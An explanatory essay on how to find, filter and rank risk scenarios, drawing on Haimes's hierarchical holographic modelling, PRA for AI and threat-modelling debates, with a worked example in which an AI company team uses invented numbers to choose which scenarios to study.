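*Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling* (Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert, 2002) describes an eight-phase procedure for systems with hundreds of failure scenarios, using military operations other than war as its example. *A Risk Assessment Methodology for Critical Transportation Infrastructure* (Haimes, Lambert and colleagues, 2002) applies the same phases to roads and bridges in Virginia. The published report omits the real case studies because their details were sensitive, and illustrates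 the method with a simplified example.

| Phase | What the team does | Virginia example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify scenarios | Describes the system from several angles and asks how each part could fail | Eight angles, including deliberate attack, weather and dependence on other services |
| 2. Filter by responsibility | Keeps the scenarios that concern the people making the decision | For senior officials, most organisational problems drop out |
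| 3. Filter by matrix | Rates likelihood and consequences in words and sets aside low and moderate risks | Five sample scenarios become three |
| 4. Check the defences | Rates each remaining scenario on eleven criteria, such as whether anyone would notice it in time | All three remain |
| 5. Rank with numbers | Replaces the words for likelihood with probabilities | Two remain if only larger death tolls matter |
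| 6. Choose responses | Compares the costs and benefits of possible measures | Four ways to reduce the damage from a bomb |
| 7. Look for omissions | Tests the chosen measures against the scenarios filtered out earlier | Described but not worked through |
| 8. Learn from use | Revises the earlier phases in the light of experience | Described but not worked through |

In the first phase, the team starts by drawing a diagram of everything that has to happen for the system to work as planned. As *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012) explains, each box also represents the set of risk scenarios in which that part of the plan fails. For deliberate attacks, the Virginia team also asked how someone could *make* the system fail.

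The five sample scenarios were a major car bombing, heavy rain that causes road accidents, a minor accident without a spill involving a vehicle carrying hazardous materials, a major rail accident near a motorway, and a power facility bombing that knocks out traffic signals. The matrix removed the hazardous-materials accident and the power facility bombing.

Experts had rated both the car bombing and the rail accident "unlikely", and the filter kept them only because of how the analysts had filled in the matrix, which places an unlikely loss of life above the threshold. The analysts' written definitions class a scenario with severe consequences and a low likelihood as a moderate risk, which the filter sets aside, so an analyst who followed the definitions would have kept only the rain.

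The power facility shows what an early filter can miss. The analysts rated the consequences of bombing it as low because they considered only the traffic signals. One of the eleven criteria in phase 4 is whether the effects would spread to other systems, an obvious concern for a power facility, but the team had already filtered out the scenario by then. Of the three scenarios that remained, a different bombing rated high on eight criteria, the rail accident on six and the rain on two. Checking the defences before applying the matrix would have required more ratings but given the team a better basis for filtering.

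Like other matrices, Phase 5 is of little help with very unlikely events, because the lowest band in the Virginia example covers every probability below 1 per cent.

Phase 7 is the most useful part to borrow, because a new safeguard changes the system and can make a discarded scenario more likely or remove the reason for discarding it. Haimes and colleagues regard filtering as a step towards considering all the scenarios together, not a substitute for it.

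### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues call their adaptation PRA for AI. They chose to cover a wide range of risks rather than study each one in depth, because they thought a rough answer to the right question was more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors start from a taxonomy of hazards with four main branches: the AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. They work through the branches one group at a time. A quick assessment covers only the broad groups, while a deep one examines individual entries and how they interact.

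Within each group, assessors make an initial judgement of how severe the harm from each pathway could be, based on comparable cases and well-known threat models, and pursue the most critical threats. They then carry out a "bottleneck analysis", which here means imagining one property of the system at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For example, they might suppose that a model has expert knowledge of industrial control systems but no better internet access than before, and ask which new harms become possible.

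This is a form of ranking by severity and has the weaknesses described earlier. Relying on well-known threat models also works against the aim of looking beyond commonly cited hazards. The taxonomy partly makes up for this, because assessors have to consider every group at least briefly. But the method sets no minimum number of scenarios, so assessors decide when they have sampled a group well enough and write down why.

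Next, they turn each chosen pathway into a detailed scenario. They rate its harm on six levels and its likelihood on nine, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report card shows the highest level in each group.

Reporting the highest risk level in a group ensures that an average doesn't hide a serious scenario, but it also makes a group look riskier if assessors have written more scenarios for it. Suppose every scenario in two groups is equally risky, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being rated too high. A group with two scenarios has a 19 per cent chance of at least one inflated rating, and a group with 20 has an 88 per cent chance. Much-discussed risks would tend to rank highest simply because they have more scenarios.

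There is little evidence that the method works. Wisakanto and colleagues report reviews by risk experts and initial user testing of a spreadsheet version, with case studies still to come. The reviewers liked that assessors break scenarios into steps, record their uncertainty and reason both forwards from a capability and backwards from a harm. They also asked for calibration exercises for assessors before they begin. None of this shows whether two teams would choose the same pathways, or whether the chosen pathways would be the important ones. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, warns that assessors may give inconsistent estimates and that preset categories may narrow their thinking.

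*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which describes a different framework, gives some idea of how far assessors agree. Two people rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 per cent of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7 per cent, though scores chosen at random would be within one level 62.5 per cent of the time. Most disagreements arose where the assessors had a written description but nothing to inspect directly. Assessors of unprecedented AI scenarios are usually in that position, and a difference of one level on the likelihood scale of PRA for AI is typically a factor of ten.

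### Why the order matters

Both procedures put finding scenarios before ranking them. *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, defends this order against the common demand to concentrate on high-priority threats from the start. A team that ranks too early may prioritise whatever came to mind first. It may stop searching once it has found a few serious threats, or enough to use up its repair budget. It may also wrongly dismiss a threat and never return to it.

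The second danger is easy to underestimate. If a system has 12 serious threats and a team stops after finding three in random order, the team has only a 1 in 4 chance of having found the worst one. The chance is lower if the worst threat is unfamiliar.

Early ranking can also reflect the interests of whoever does it. The blog's example is academic research on language-model security, much of which has dealt with model theft. Theft is a priority for companies that own models, but it is perhaps less important to the public than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

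Finding threats first takes time, because a structured search produces a longer list that somebody has to sort while the company is waiting to release its model. Shostack + Friends accept that speed matters and ask researchers to measure what the extra effort achieves. They also want researchers to test whether different people, or the same person at different times, would rank the same threats in the same order. As a compromise, Campos and colleagues suggest reviewing unexpected test findings quickly at first, then more thoroughly reviewing the problems that turn out to be significant.

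Carpenter and colleagues would separate the steps further by giving them to different people. One group writes detailed accounts of catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The two groups repeat the process so each can learn from the other's work.

The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction, but did not ask insurers how likely the attack was.

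Carpenter and colleagues favour keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, on the basis of a mathematical model. Independence also has a practical benefit, because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are badly placed to judge its probability, as each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely. If a story has five independent details and each has an even chance of being right, the whole story has only about a 3 per cent chance. Writers who also had to estimate the probabilities might avoid stories for which this was difficult.

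Separation also has drawbacks. It requires two trained groups and a lasting institution to run them. Information can be lost in the handover, as when an underwriter who knows little about AI misjudges a step that the writer understood well. The underwriter must also estimate the probability of the general kind of event, since the exact story will almost certainly never happen. Carpenter and colleagues show that their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, but past events offer little guidance on disasters with no precedent, so this is a weak test. A small team could get much of the benefit by having one member write the scenarios and another estimate their likelihood without seeing the first member's opinion.

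### A worked selection

The following example puts the steps in order for a team at an AI company. Every number in it is invented. The team has 20 weeks of specialists' time and sets aside four of them at the start for scenarios that are not on its list, because the listed scenarios would otherwise use up all the time. One member has written eight scenarios, and another has estimated ranges for their likelihood and severity.

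| Scenario | Chance per year (invented) | Deaths if it happens (invented) | Expected deaths per year (invented) | Response available to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical assistant gives many users the same wrong advice about doses | 1–100% | 2–200 | 18 | Have pharmacists check advice on doses |
| An AI agent that controls grid equipment cuts the power by mistake | 0.1–10% | 1–100 | 0.9 | Put fixed limits on grid commands |
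| An intruder gets into an electricity company by phishing and cuts the power | 0.01–1% | 10–1,000 | 0.9 | Put fixed limits on grid commands |
| Outsiders steal the model's weights and misuse them | 0.1–10% | 2–200 | 1.8 | Require two people to approve every copy |
| An employee copies the weights for a criminal group | 0.1–10% | 2–200 | 1.8 | Require two people to approve every copy |
| The model helps a novice make a biological weapon | 0.001–0.1% | 1,000–100,000 | 9 | Strengthen the filters on dangerous requests |
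| Criminals use another company's published model to attack hospitals | 1–100% | 4–400 | 36 | None |
| A shopping agent refunds the wrong amounts | Near certain | 0 | 0 | Limit the size of refunds |

The team estimates the average of each range as 30 per cent of its top value, because high values pull an average up. For the biological weapon, the average chance is 0.03 per cent and the average death toll is 30,000, so the expected number of deaths is 0.0003 × 30,000 = 9 a year.

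The team groups the two power cuts together because both depend on the same limits on grid commands, and the two thefts together because both depend on the same approval rule. This leaves six groups.

The team applies a *severity floor* by dropping any group whose worst case is below 150 deaths, whether the deaths happen at once or over a year. This removes only the refunds. If the team had applied the floor before grouping, it would also have dropped the grid agent's mistake, which could kill at most 100 people. That would have halved the expected deaths in the grid group, even though one study would cover both power cuts.

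Ranking the scenarios by expected deaths puts the published model first (36), followed by medical advice (18), the biological weapon (9), theft of the weights (3.6) and the grid (1.8).

*Weigh the value of each analysis.* The team lacks the figures for a full value-of-information calculation, so it uses a rough substitute:

value per week = expected deaths × chance that the study changes a decision × share of deaths the new decision would prevent ÷ weeks of study

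For medical advice, this is 18 × 0.25 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.45. The formula leaves out the cost of the response itself, which the team would have to consider before adopting it.

| Group | Expected deaths per year (invented) | Chance of changing a decision (invented) | Share of deaths prevented (invented) | Weeks of study (invented) | Value per week (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18 | 25% | 40% | 4 | 0.45 |
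| Biological weapon | 9 | 40% | 50% | 8 | 0.225 |
| Grid | 1.8 | 50% | 80% | 4 | 0.18 |
| Theft of the weights | 3.6 | 30% | 50% | 6 | 0.09 |
| Published model | 36 | 0% | 0% | 4 | 0 |

With 16 weeks to spend, the team studies medical advice, the biological weapon and the grid.

Simpler rules would have produced different selections. A team that ranked the groups by expected deaths would have studied the published model, medical advice and the biological weapon, and spent four weeks on a danger it could do nothing about. If it had ranked them by their worst cases instead, it would have chosen the biological weapon, the grid and the published model, and missed medical advice, the group where a week of work does the most good.

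### Which choices survive a change

The team now changes two of the invented inputs to see how much the selection depends on them. First, it makes the biological weapon ten times less likely, which reduces the expected deaths to 0.9 a year and the value of studying that scenario to 0.0225 per week. Second, it supposes that a study of the published model would have a 20 per cent chance of changing what hospitals do, and that the change would prevent 20 per cent of the deaths. The value of that study would then rise from 0 to 0.36 per week.

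| Inputs | Groups studied | Weeks left for unlisted scenarios (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Medical advice, biological weapon, grid | 4 |
| Biological weapon ten times less likely | Medical advice, grid, theft of the weights | 6 |
| Hospitals would act on the findings | Medical advice, published model, biological weapon | 4 |
| Both changes | Medical advice, published model, grid | 8 |

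Only medical advice survives every change. The team can start that study at once, without arguing about the other estimates.

The biological weapon's place in the selection is much less secure. The theft of the weights would replace it if the weapon's average chance were about a third of the team's figure, and the team's own range covers a factor of 100. No expert could estimate the chance precisely enough to settle the matter. The team could instead decide always to study any group that might kill more than 10,000 people. If the lower estimate were correct, studying the biological weapon rather than the theft would reduce the expected benefit of the whole selection from 3.06 to 2.70 lives a year. A team worried about catastrophes would have good reason to accept that modest loss as protection against a mistake in the least certain number in the table.

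The published model's place depends on whether anyone would use the results. The team should phone a few hospitals to find out before it commits four weeks to the grid.

The team can use part of its reserve to collect scenarios from outsiders. It should keep the rest until the main studies are finished, and then recheck the scenarios it set aside, as Haimes and colleagues recommend in phase 7. If the biological study leads the company to strengthen its filters, for example, someone whom the filters turn away might try to steal the weights or switch to the published model. The team's own work could therefore have made both of the groups it set aside more dangerous.
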